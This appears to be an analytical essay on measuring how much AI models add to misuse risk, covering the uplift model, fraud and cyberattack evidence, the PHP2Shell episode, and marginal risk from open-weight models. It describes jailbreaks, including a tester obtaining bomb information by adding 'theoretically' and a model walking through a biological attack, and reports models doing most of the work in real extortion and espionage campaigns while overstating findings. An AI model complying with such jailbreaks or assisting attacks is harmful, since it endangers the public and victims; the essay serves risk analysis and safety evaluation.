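Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose estimating the effect of safeguards from a test instead. Their "uplift model" covers novices with less than $30,000 and measures how much time an attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers helped develop the model, presents it as the link between safeguard performance and remaining risk.

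The central formula is:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage a successful attempt does, and *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who works on the attack for time *t*. The distribution *f(t)* describes how long attackers persist before they give up, which is their willingness to pay, measured in time. The integral multiplies the chance of success at each length of time by the share of attackers who stop then, and adds up the results to give the average chance of success across attackers.

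The harm that an AI model adds is the risk when people have the model with its safeguards, minus the risk in a world without the model. An analyst calculates the first risk using a curve called p_post and the second using a curve called p_none. Clymer and colleagues define p_none, but their printed formula for the risk without the model mistakenly uses p_pre, the curve for a model with no safeguards. Anyone who followed the misprint would compare a protected model with an unprotected one and wrongly conclude that releasing the protected model makes the world safer.

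To find p_post, the developer starts from p_pre and measures how much time the safeguards add. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to ask. A red team, a group of people who try to defeat the safeguards, tries to get useful answers to the requests. The developer records how many requests each member gets answered and how long it takes. Team members keep their accounts, but whenever the system would have banned one of them, the developer adds the time a novice would need to regain access. A separate test estimates that delay.

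Suppose an attacker needs answers to 200 requests and can use 10 answers a week. Without safeguards, the work takes 20 weeks. If the attacker spends an average of 2.4 hours getting each request past the safeguards, that adds 480 hours, or 12 weeks at 40 hours a week. The work then takes 32 weeks.

Safeguards stretch the curve, so an attacker takes longer to reach any given chance of success. This can be written as p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q), where *p_pre* and *p_post* are the chances of success without and with safeguards, *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is the number that the attacker makes in a week and *E(r)* is the time spent evading the safeguards. In this model, safeguards prevent harm only by making some attackers give up before they succeed, because an attacker who never gave up would eventually have the same chance of success as without them.

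### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Each year 200 people attempt a particular attack, which takes 40 weeks without AI, 20 weeks with an unprotected model and 32 weeks with a protected one. Anyone who gives up before then fails, and anyone who persists long enough has a 5% chance of success. The time people persist is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 weeks, so about 9.5% of those still working give up each week.

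Because the chance of success is either zero or 5%, the integral is 5% of the share of people who persist long enough. For an exponential distribution, that share is e^(−n/m), where n is the number of weeks needed and m is the mean of the distribution. For the unaided attack, the share is e⁻⁴, or 1.8%.

| Scenario | Weeks needed | Share who persist | People who persist | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
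| No model | 40 | 1.8% | 3.7 | 0.18 |
| Model without safeguards | 20 | 13.5% | 27.1 | 1.35 |
| Model with safeguards | 32 | 4.1% | 8.2 | 0.41 |

Without the model, the attack succeeds about once every five and a half years. A model without safeguards halves the time needed and makes successes more than seven times as common, at about four every three years. With safeguards, the attack succeeds about once every two and a half years.

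The unprotected model therefore adds 1.17 successes a year and the protected one adds 0.22, so the safeguards prevent about 81% of the added successes. Multiplying these figures by the damage per success gives the expected harm, which a developer can compare with the burden the safeguards place on honest users.

### How many people give up just short of success

Now suppose that persistence is spread evenly between 0 and 100 weeks, so that as many people give up in the ninetieth week as in the first. Without AI, 60% of the 200 people last the necessary 40 weeks, and 5% of those 120 people succeed, so there are 6 successes a year. With the unprotected model, 80% last the necessary 20 weeks, so there are 8 successes. The model still halves the time needed, but successes rise by only a third instead of more than sevenfold.

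The results differ mostly because people persist for an average of 50 weeks in the even distribution and 10 in the exponential one. If the exponential distribution also had a mean of 50 weeks, halving the time would raise successes from 4.5 to 6.7. A model increases successes by the largest proportion when almost everybody would otherwise give up before succeeding.

However, a large proportional increase is not always a large increase in harm. The model adds 2 successes a year in the even distribution, compared with 1.17 in the original example. The added successes come from people who would give up between week 20 and week 40, because they last long enough only if they have the model. There are 40 such people in the even distribution and about 23 in the original example, and in each case 5% of them succeed with the model.

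Analysts rarely know how many such people there are. People who give up on an attack seldom announce it, and the police may never hear of them. Righetti made one of the few estimates, using past terrorist plots and a survey of specialists and forecasters. As a rough check, Righetti also looked at how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. Righetti estimated that roughly half of the remaining would-be attackers drop out with each doubling of the time required. Of those who spend at least a month on a biological attack, about 32% last three months, 16% six months, 8% a year and 4% two years.

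If the 200 people in the example followed this pattern, halving the time needed would roughly double the successes.

| How long attackers persist | People who quit between weeks 20 and 40 | Successes: no model | Successes: no safeguards | Successes: safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 10 weeks | 23 | 0.18 | 1.35 | 0.41 |
| Even, 0 to 100 weeks | 40 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Righetti's estimate | 21 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

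Righetti's estimate is very uncertain. The share of would-be attackers who keep trying for a year could be from 2% to 30%, and much of the evidence concerns shootings and bombings, whose perpetrators may be more or less patient than biological attackers. The surveyed specialists and forecasters expected biological attackers to give up sooner, and only about 1% to last two years.

The share of added successes that the safeguards prevent varies less than the number of attacks. It is 81% in the exponential case, 60% in the even one and about 75% with Righetti's estimate. A developer might therefore be fairly confident that its safeguards prevent most of the harm its model would add, while having little idea how many attacks that is. It would need that number to decide whether the safeguards are worth their cost.

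The sudden jump from no chance to a 5% chance is also artificial. In the survey that Righetti used, the median respondent estimated that someone with a science or engineering degree would have a 0.8% chance of making an influenza virus after three months of work, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. Suppose a model let people work twice as fast. Someone who gives up after three months would then have a 3.5% chance instead of 0.8%, and someone who gives up after six months would have a 7% chance instead of 3.5%. Unlike in the invented example, even people who would have persisted without the model become more likely to succeed.

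On these estimates, people willing to spend at least a year account for 63% of the expected successes without AI, although few attackers last that long. Righetti concludes that to raise the overall success rate much, a model would have to help people who now quit after three to six months. That would be hard, because the model would have to make a novice competent within a few months. Active Site's eight-week trial covered only the beginning of that period, and its participants worked part-time.

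### Time is not the only thing that changes

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They list six assumptions and say some are false, but that a developer can set each one cautiously enough to avoid understating the risk. One of the six is that AI affects the risk only by changing how much time an attack takes.

An AI model could also give attackers a better plan, making those who finish more likely to succeed. If it raised the chance of success from 5% to 10% as well as halving the time, the original example would have 2.7 successes a year instead of 1.35. Safeguards that only delayed attackers would reduce this to 0.82, still more than four times the figure without the model. A developer that measured only the time saved would miss half of the successes, with or without the safeguards.

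A model might also change how long people persist. Someone who gets a clear answer after each setback may carry on longer. If access to the unprotected model raised the mean time from 10 weeks to 15, there would be 2.6 successes a year. People could instead give up sooner if they came to find the model less helpful, as participants in the Active Site trial did.

A model could also make an attack less expensive. Righetti puts the cost of the equipment for making a virus at $10,000 to $100,000, which many people cannot afford. If a model found a cheaper method, some of them could attempt an attack, even if the method saved no time. A model could also help a successful attacker do more damage, for instance by choosing a more dangerous pathogen. Righetti estimates that adding this sort of help to the main scenario raises the expected deaths from about 14,000 to about 52,000 a year, with no increase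 in the number of people able to make a virus.

The assumption can also make safeguards look less useful than they are. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that checks users' identities and reports the most serious cases to the police. Their model counts a ban as lost time, but many people would worry more about prison than about losing a week, and some would never send a first request.

The model also assumes that attempts are independent of one another, but a single event can help many attackers at once. For example, somebody might publish a universal jailbreak, a method that gets almost any request past the safeguards. In the invented example, successes would eventually rise from 0.41 back to 1.35 a year. Clymer and colleagues simulated such a failure with their own example numbers and found that the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, because attackers still had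 months of work to do. That would leave enough time for a developer that had promised to repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month. Such a promise would not help against an attack that takes a few days, a problem that Clymer and colleagues leave open.

For this reason, the uplift model is better suited to a long biological project than to most cybercrime. When an AI agent can attack thousands of targets in a day, few attackers give up for lack of time. The price of each attempt and the number of targets that become worth attacking matter more. The uplift model also compares the developer's AI with no AI, so it overstates the added harm if attackers can switch to another AI.

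### The number of attempts

The assumption that the number of attempts stays fixed matters most for the argument from cost. It excludes the most familiar way a lower cost adds harm, which is that an easier attack attracts more people. It also excludes attackers using the time they save to try again.

Suppose that 400 people a year attempt the attack if the unprotected model is available, and 200 if it isn't. In the original example, successes with the model double to 2.71, and the number that the model adds rises from 1.17 to 2.52. It is better to estimate the number of attempts separately for each scenario. A developer who used 400 in both to be cautious would slightly underestimate the added number, at 2.34, because successes without the model would also double, from 0.18 to 0.37.

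Righetti's main scenario assumes that people without a doctorate in laboratory biology become twice as likely to try, because they know that AI has made success much more likely. This assumption is a judgement based on very little data. Without it, Righetti's central estimates would imply roughly a fourfold rise in the risk of an epidemic instead of a sevenfold one.

The judgement is plausible, since people are more willing to spend months on a project that might work. Righetti notes that terrorists have often avoided infectious pathogens explicitly because they are difficult to use. They have other reasons too, since most terrorists are not trying to kill as many people as possible, and an epidemic could kill their own supporters. The COVID-19 pandemic showed how much damage a virus can do, but it does not seem to have made ISIS or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons. Making a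 virus easier to produce might change the minds of people who were put off by the difficulty, but it would not affect those who had no wish to cause an epidemic.

The number of attempts also changes for reasons unrelated to cost. Righetti cites figures showing that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and news coverage of one attack may inspire others. If attacks became more common after the release of a powerful model, the model would not necessarily be the cause.

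## Checking whether cheaper attacks have led to more attacks

The argument's third premise is that lowering the cost of causing harm leads to more harm. Capable chatbots have been public since late 2022, so researchers can now check this against what attackers have done. To confirm it, they would have to show that attacks have become more common or more damaging, and that AI caused the increase. Most published evidence shows only that some attackers use AI.

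### What each kind of evidence can show

Because AI developers can read what their users ask for, their misuse reports give the most detail about what an attacker wanted and how much of the work the model did. But a developer can observe only its own service, so it learns nothing about people who run open-weight models on their own machines. It also may not notice a customer who splits an attack into innocent-looking requests.

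Attackers also steal access to models. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes an AI agent that looks for unprotected models on the internet and uses them to plan and carry out break-ins, for up to 100,000 steps without a person's approval. The model's owner pays for the computing, and the attacker avoids being banned by a provider. The security company Symantec captured the agent's instructions with a decoy made to look like an unprotected model. The instructions show how the agent was supposed to work, but not how many victims it had.

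Companies also choose which cases to publish. A report about a foiled attack makes the developer look vigilant and, less directly, makes its model look powerful. Security firms sell protection against the attacks they describe. The reports may still be accurate, but they are more likely to include dramatic cases than the many attempts in which AI didn't help.

Police and insurance figures measure harm more directly, but police figures leave out crimes that victims never report, and insurance figures include only what customers claim. Police and insurers also don't usually find out whether the attacker used AI, because a fraudulent email looks much the same to the victim either way. Incident databases, which collect cases from news stories and court records, can connect AI to particular attacks. But they also grow when journalists become more interested in AI, and they leave out attacks that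 didn't involve it.

Controlled experiments are the best way to show that AI caused a difference, because they have a comparison group. But their subjects are volunteers, and the experiments stop well before anyone gets hurt.

A rise in AI-driven attacks, like the "marked rise" that the National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026, does not show that AI has increased the total number of attacks. If every burglar in a town started using an electric drill, burglaries with drills would rise sharply even if the total number of burglaries stayed the same.

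### Phishing and fraud

If cheaper attacks have led to more attacks, the increase should be easiest to find in phishing and fraud, because language models have been able to write convincing messages for years. Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, used OpenAI's models to write personalized messages to more than 600 British members of parliament, but did not send them. Hazell estimated that a criminal could produce 1,000 such messages for about $10.

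*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) tested AI-written phishing messages on 101 volunteers, divided into four groups. In one group, 54% clicked a link in messages from an AI system that researched each person online and wrote the message without human help. The click rate was also 54% for messages from human experts, 56% for messages from AI with some human help, and 12% for generic phishing emails. Each group had about 25 people, so the true rate for the fully automated messages could be anywhere from 35% to 72%, but the gap between them and the generic emails is unlikely to be due to chance.

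If an expert charges $40 an hour and spends half an hour on a message, the message costs $20, and a one-cent message that works equally well is 2,000 times cheaper. This is strong evidence for the second premise, at least for this step of the crime. But for a click to lead to a theft, the victim still has to hand over a password or send money, the bank has to let the payment through, and the criminal needs accounts to move the money through.

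Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center grew from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2022 and almost $21 billion in 2025. They nearly tripled in the three years before ChatGPT came out, at the end of November 2022, and roughly doubled in the three years after, though the dollar increase was larger in the later period ($10.6 billion against $6.8 billion). Because the rise began well before ChatGPT, a graph that starts in 2022 could easily lead readers to attribute it to AI.

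Losses also grew much more in some types of fraud than in others. In business email compromise, a criminal pretends to be a manager or supplier and persuades a company to pay a false bill. Good writing matters a great deal in this crime, yet reported losses stayed between $2.7 billion and $3 billion a year from 2022 to 2024. Investment fraud losses rose from $3.3 billion to $6.6 billion over the same period, about half of the total increase. Criminals often spend weeks befriending a victim before they suggest an investment, and a chatbot could do much of that work in any language. But losses from investment fraud had already more than doubled in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT was released.

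In 2025 the FBI also received about 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million, or 4% of all reported losses. The share caused by AI could be much higher, since many victims cannot tell that a model wrote the messages they received. It could also be lower, because a criminal who used AI might have succeeded without it. AI could therefore be responsible for much of the growth since 2022 or for very little. Still, the cost of writing a message has fallen 2,000-fold and fraud has grown far less than that, so writing messages was probably not what limited most fraudsters.

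### Break-ins that once took a team

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The victims were at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The model looked for ways in, collected passwords, helped decide which data to take and wrote the ransom notes. Some of the demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic did not say what share of the work the model did, but argued that such an operation would once have needed a team.

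Anthropic did estimate Claude's share of the work in an espionage campaign that it detected the following month and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It put the share at 80% to 90%, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The group attacked about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Claude sometimes invented passwords or overstated what it had found, so the attackers had to check its results.

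The share of work that a model does is not a measure of how many attacks a group carries out. A group that automates 90% of its labour could in principle run ten times as many operations with the same staff, if the remaining 10% is its only constraint. Anthropic's report documented one campaign and did not compare the group's output with earlier years, so it does not show whether the group attacked more targets than before.

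In February 2026, Amazon's security researchers described a case closer to the usual worry about unskilled attackers. A Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited technical ability used commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools. Within about five weeks, the attackers got into more than 600 firewalls (devices that control traffic into and out of a network) in over 55 countries. They looked for devices whose login pages were open to the internet and tried weak passwords, without exploiting any software flaws. When they met better defences, they usually moved on to an easier target.

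This is probably the best public example of AI helping a weak attacker do more. But criminals have had password-guessing programs for decades, and nobody knows how many of the 600 devices this attacker would have reached with those alone. AI added a lot of volume, but the attacker's failures suggest it did not add enough skill to defeat a reasonably careful defender.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

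About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers published fixes for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers had found worrying bugs in PHP in 2024 but could not exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif built working exploits with the help of AI.

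Many people feared that attackers would use AI to do the same within hours of the announcement, long before most websites had installed the fix. The episode was an unusually good test of the third premise because the flaws were public, there were millions of potential targets, and anyone could try.

Many people tried to exploit PHP2Shell. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported on 22 October that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) lists 1,187 internet addresses that made attempts in the first five days. New addresses appeared at a steady rate of about 130 a day over the weekend. If the method had worked, that rate would probably have risen as more attackers took it up. By 28 October, GreyNoise's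 *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) had recorded 209,276 attempts and two successes, both from a single address and against GreyNoise's own deliberately vulnerable decoys. These numbers don't give a success rate, because many attempts reach servers that were never vulnerable, but they show that the number of attempts is a poor measure of harm.

One reason for the failures was that the flaws were hard to exploit. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to dozens of experts, most of the published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. Attackers had to adapt the method to each type of target. Defenders had also prepared. According to Whittaker, the largest web hosts received the fixes before the public did, and the secret was largely kept. Japan's banks went offline as a precaution. The flaws might have caused much more harm if defenders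 had been slower, so the quiet first week is not evidence that the flaws were harmless.

The early reports were unreliable. The security firm Sophos announced a successful attack, then retracted the claim. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, reported that attackers who appeared to be using an AI agent had stolen password data from a European government agency within two hours of getting in through PHP2Shell. The company later said it could not confirm that the intruders had used the PHP flaws, according to an update to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026).

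Meanwhile, a real campaign went unreported for several days. The Israeli security firm Dream found that a suspected Chinese group had used PHP2Shell, together with a flaw in the Linux operating system, to take full control of firewalls. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, gives the figures at each stage:

| Stage of the campaign | Firewalls |
|---|---|
| Visible on the internet | About 19,000 |
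| Replied with their software version | About 5,000 |
| In the chosen countries and running suitable software | 240 |
| Broken into | 24 |
| Attacked further | 2 |

Other accounts put the number of break-ins at 25. On the remaining 22 firewalls, the group only left a hidden program that would let it return later. The two it pursued appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Most of the break-ins took place on 23 and 24 October, when experts were still saying that no attack had succeeded, and the public learned of them around 28 October. This campaign took four or five days to come to light even though security firms were watching the devices closely, so quieter campaigns could take much longer.

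The group had installed Claude Code and set up an attack tool with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). The style of nearly 40 of its scripts also suggested that a model had helped write them. This is fairly good evidence that the group used AI, but much weaker evidence that it needed to, because one expert recognised the work of an actor already known for attacking firewalls and similar devices. AI may have helped the group finish a custom exploit within two or three days of the announcement, but nobody has estimated how long it would have taken without AI.

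Jones (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*, reported that Palo Alto Networks had confirmed attacks on a small number of its customers' firewalls. On 30 October, Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reported that more than 22.6 million systems were potentially affected, but that no WordPress site had been compromised. In November, another PHP flaw reopened the same route of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the security field had overreacted.

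AI made it easier to discover how to exploit the flaws, and trying a published exploit took almost no effort. Making one work reliably against a particular system remained difficult, and only skilled attackers were known to have done so on a meaningful scale. Novices could have carried out the mass attacks that people feared only if someone had published an exploit that worked without adaptation.

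### Extremists and lone attackers

Extremists use AI as well. By July 2026 there were more than 30 known cases in which someone had used it as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack, with more than 70 deaths linked to them. That death count includes everyone killed in an attack where the attacker used AI in this way, whether the help was decisive or trivial, so it does not measure how many deaths AI caused.

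On 1 January 2025, a US Army special forces soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring several people, and killed himself. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and where to buy fireworks. However, he had years of military training, and he loaded the truck with fireworks and fuel that anyone could buy. AI was part of his preparation, but he could very likely have done the same thing with a search engine.

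In *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, Klempner (2026) argues that AI could matter much more to isolated people with no such training. Manuals and scientific papers were already available, but a model can also answer follow-up questions, such as why an attempt failed, and so take the place of a knowledgeable accomplice. Klempner's employer, Alice, sells AI safety services. In February 2026, its testers posed as a lone attacker and questioned several leading models in ordinary conversation, without technical tricks. In one 54-page session, a model helped with every stage from acquiring a dangerous biological material to using it. Another model refused a question about a bomb, then answered it when the tester added the word "theoretically". Specialists with PhDs judged which answers were both unsafe and practical enough to act on.

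These tests show that the safeguards of early 2026 could fail against a patient user, but not that anyone has carried out an attack because of such a failure or that a novice could have followed the instructions. In the biology trials described earlier, novices with AI did far better at on-screen tasks than in a laboratory. Klempner also argues that fewer would-be attackers would give up if a model saved them effort, but this argument relies on the same uncertain dropout pattern that Righetti estimated.

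Many extremists choose methods that need hardly any skill, such as driving a car into a crowd. AI can do little to make these attacks easier. It would most help people who want to use a more complicated weapon and would otherwise fail, and they are a small fraction of the already small number of extremists. An investigator trying to show that AI made such an attack possible would need evidence that the attacker had been stuck, that a model solved the problem, and that easily available sources would not have solved it. Chat logs could provide much of this evidence, but investigators rarely publish them in enough detail.

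### Blocked or merely delayed

So far, the known harm from AI-assisted attacks is real but much smaller than the fall in some costs would suggest. One explanation is that other obstacles still hold attackers back, in which case making the same steps even cheaper will add little harm. Another is that the harm lags behind the technology, because criminals need time to learn new tools, investigations are slow, and many victims don't yet know they were attacked. A developer who wrongly assumes the first explanation could release a dangerous model because the past year's known harm was low.

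Bottlenecks explain much of email fraud better than a lag does. Criminals have had cheap, persuasive text for about four years, long enough to adopt it, yet losses from business email compromise barely changed in the first two. A lag is more plausible for cyberattacks, because models that could complete a whole simulated network attack appeared only in 2026. Developers also kept the strongest ones behind safeguards or away from the public, which may have prevented some of the expected attacks.

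The most useful data for distinguishing the two explanations would be a regular count of how far attacks get before they fail, sorted by the attacker's skill. If novices make more and more attempts but keep failing at the same step, that step is a bottleneck, but if a growing share get past it as models improve, the effect was only delayed. Investigators already reconstruct attacks step by step for individual victims, but few pool their results or record how skilled the attacker already was.

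Prices in criminal markets would also be useful evidence. If AI is replacing skilled labour, the fees that criminals charge for writing exploits or running break-ins should fall, possibly before the number of victims rises. Steady fees would suggest that buyers still need something a model cannot provide. Fraud figures by language offer another test. Few foreign criminals write good Japanese or Finnish, so cheap translation should have raised fraud in those languages more than in English. Comparing languages would also control for some of the other influences on fraud that affect every country at once, such as the price of cryptocurrency.

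Outsiders could also compare attacks before and after a capable model becomes available without safeguards, for example when a developer publishes its weights. A rise concentrated in the kinds of attack the model is good at would be much stronger evidence that the model contributed than a general rise would be, especially if it began soon after the release.

None of these methods works well for rare catastrophes. In the previous section's invented example, an unprotected model raised the number of successful attacks from 0.18 to 1.35 a year. About five years in six would pass without a success at the lower rate, and about one in four at the higher rate (e⁻¹·³⁵ = 0.26). A single year without a success would therefore be only weak evidence that the model had made no difference, since it would be about three times as likely in that case. Waiting for enough biological attacks to settle the question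 would defeat the purpose of asking it, which is to help prevent them. Data about earlier stages are more useful, such as how many people without a laboratory affiliation try to order dangerous genetic material, and how many of them know enough to ask for the right material.

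## Finding what attackers could use instead

Even if a developer has shown that its model lowers the cost of an attack and that more attacks would follow, restricting the model prevents those additional attacks only if it raises the cost again. This is the argument's fourth premise.

After a model is restricted, an attacker can get around the restriction, use another tool, or work unaided. Most attackers will choose whichever takes the least money and effort, so that option determines how hard the attack is. Making either of the other two harder makes no difference.

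In the invented example used for the uplift model, 200 people a year attempt an attack that takes 20 weeks with an unprotected model, 32 weeks with a protected one and 40 weeks without AI. If a slightly weaker open-weight model allows the attack in 25 weeks, attackers who know about it have no reason to spend 32 weeks with the protected model. About 16 of the 200 people (e⁻²·⁵, or 8.2%) persist for 25 weeks, and 5% of those succeed, which gives 0.82 successes a year.

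| What attackers can use | Weeks needed | Successes a year | Successes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | 20 | 1.35 | – |
| Model with safeguards, no alternative | 32 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Model with safeguards, open-weight alternative | 25 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

(The last column uses unrounded figures.) The open-weight model removes almost half of the restriction's benefit, and stronger safeguards on the developer's own model would not restore it. Even if those safeguards made the attack take 39 weeks, attackers could do it in 25 with the open-weight model. If a better open-weight model allowed the attack in 20 weeks, the restriction would prevent nothing.

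The alternative also changes the estimate of how much harm the unprotected model adds. It adds 1.17 successes a year compared with a world without AI, but 0.53 compared with a world that already has the open-weight model. The second figure is the unprotected model's marginal risk.

Real attackers do not all have the same alternatives. Some would not know how to run a large open-weight model or could not afford the chips, although many companies run such models for paying customers. If half of the 200 people could not use the open-weight model, the restriction would prevent 0.74 successes a year and leave 0.61. Other attackers might choose the open-weight model even if it were slower, because nobody can ban them or report them to the police for what they ask a model on their own machine. Some developers' safeguards are also much weaker than others', so the easiest alternative may be another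 company's closed model.

### Marginal risk and the drifting baseline

Marginal risk became a central idea in 2024, when researchers and officials were debating whether developers should be free to publish model weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that anyone worried about open-weight models should compare their risks with those already posed by closed models and the internet. They found that most studies of misuse had not done this. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead.

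Open-weight models were further behind the best closed models in 2024. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite an Epoch AI estimate from that year that put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. They also warn that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence that publishing weights is safe, because models' abilities are growing quickly.

By 2026 open-weight models were good enough at hacking that the developer of a closed model also had to ask what its model added to the open ones. Some writers were also reconsidering their views. After the PHP flaws and other disclosures of October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that this was when "the cyber risks of AI models started to materialize". Lambert still took the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people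 were being brought in to fix the flaws.

Marginal risk can mislead when several developers have similar models. Suppose two companies each offer an unprotected model that allows the invented attack in 20 weeks, and there is no open-weight alternative. If only one adds safeguards, attackers switch to the other's model and there are still 1.35 successes a year. If both do, successes fall to 0.41. Each company could truthfully claim that its own model's marginal risk is zero, although the two models together add 1.17 successes a year. Özcan and colleagues describe a real version of this problem, in which one company can publish a model with minimal evaluation even though another would consider it too dangerous to publish.

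The same thing can happen over time. Imagine ten open-weight models released one after another, each shortening the invented attack by two weeks, so that it eventually takes 20 weeks instead of 40. The first adds only 0.04 successes a year, and the tenth adds only about 0.25 to the total reached with the ninth. A developer who compared each model with the one before might approve all ten, even though together they would raise successes from 0.18 to 1.35 a year. Bengio and colleagues warn about this gradual build-up.

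OpenAI's fixed comparison with the tools of 2021 would reveal this build-up, but the decision to restrict a particular model should depend on a comparison with today's tools. The 2021 comparison is more useful for deciding whether the total danger has grown enough to need other measures, such as better defences or a restriction on several developers at once.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic has drafted a scale that applies the idea of marginal risk to jailbreaks (methods of getting past a model's safeguards). It published the draft soon after the US government lifted its export-control directive of June 2026. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic understood the directive as a response to a jailbreak and argued that other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. There was no agreed way to determine how much the jailbreak had added to what attackers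 could already do.

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 to 4, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score four things:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
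- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn of it.

The four scores add up to a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and score the jailbreak zero overall, however easy it is to find or use. Riegler and colleagues say that for the gain to be zero, a publicly available tool must produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent harness and no extra expert help.

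Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have counted as severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because the flaw is well known and every security scanner detects it.

A score of zero seems right for Log4Shell, but partly because defenders have responded to it. A jailbreak's score can also fall to zero because attackers have a new tool that defenders have not yet responded to. If an open-weight model could find unknown flaws in browsers, a jailbreak that unlocked the same ability in a closed model would score zero, even though browsers were still just as vulnerable. That score would correctly show that fixing the jailbreak would prevent little harm, but it would not mean the ability had become harmless.

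The draft also fits skilled attackers better than novices. The question about capability gain is whether a jailbreak helps experts "and not only novices", so a jailbreak that let thousands of beginners do what experts already can might score low. The argument from cost is largely about such beginners. The condition about expert help partly corrects this, since a public tool that only an expert can use should not count as equivalent. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because a low score for a jailbreak of one of its models is an argument against government intervention. Outsiders would not have much reason to trust the scores until other companies and governments adopted the scale and applied it themselves.

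Anthropic uses the same reasoning to decide what its public models should block. It aims to have Claude Fable 5 block searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, and in principle allow searches for flaws that many of them can find, because defenders need to find and fix these flaws. Anthropic therefore has to move this boundary whenever competing models improve.

### How far open-weight models trail

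Restricting a closed model is most useful until an equally capable open-weight model appears. Researchers estimate how long that takes by taking an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and finding how much earlier a closed model first scored as high.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag using a general index of ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. A lag measured on release day is therefore the shortest that attackers who rely on open-weight models will face. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days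 behind.

The lag may be longer for hacking. Lee and Barry (2026) estimated it in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model on that index in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160, between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

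| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a shorter lag for hacking than for overall ability, though others have found a longer one. It tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, and judged it about equal overall to a closed model from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In hacking, it judged GLM-5.2 equal to a closed model from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

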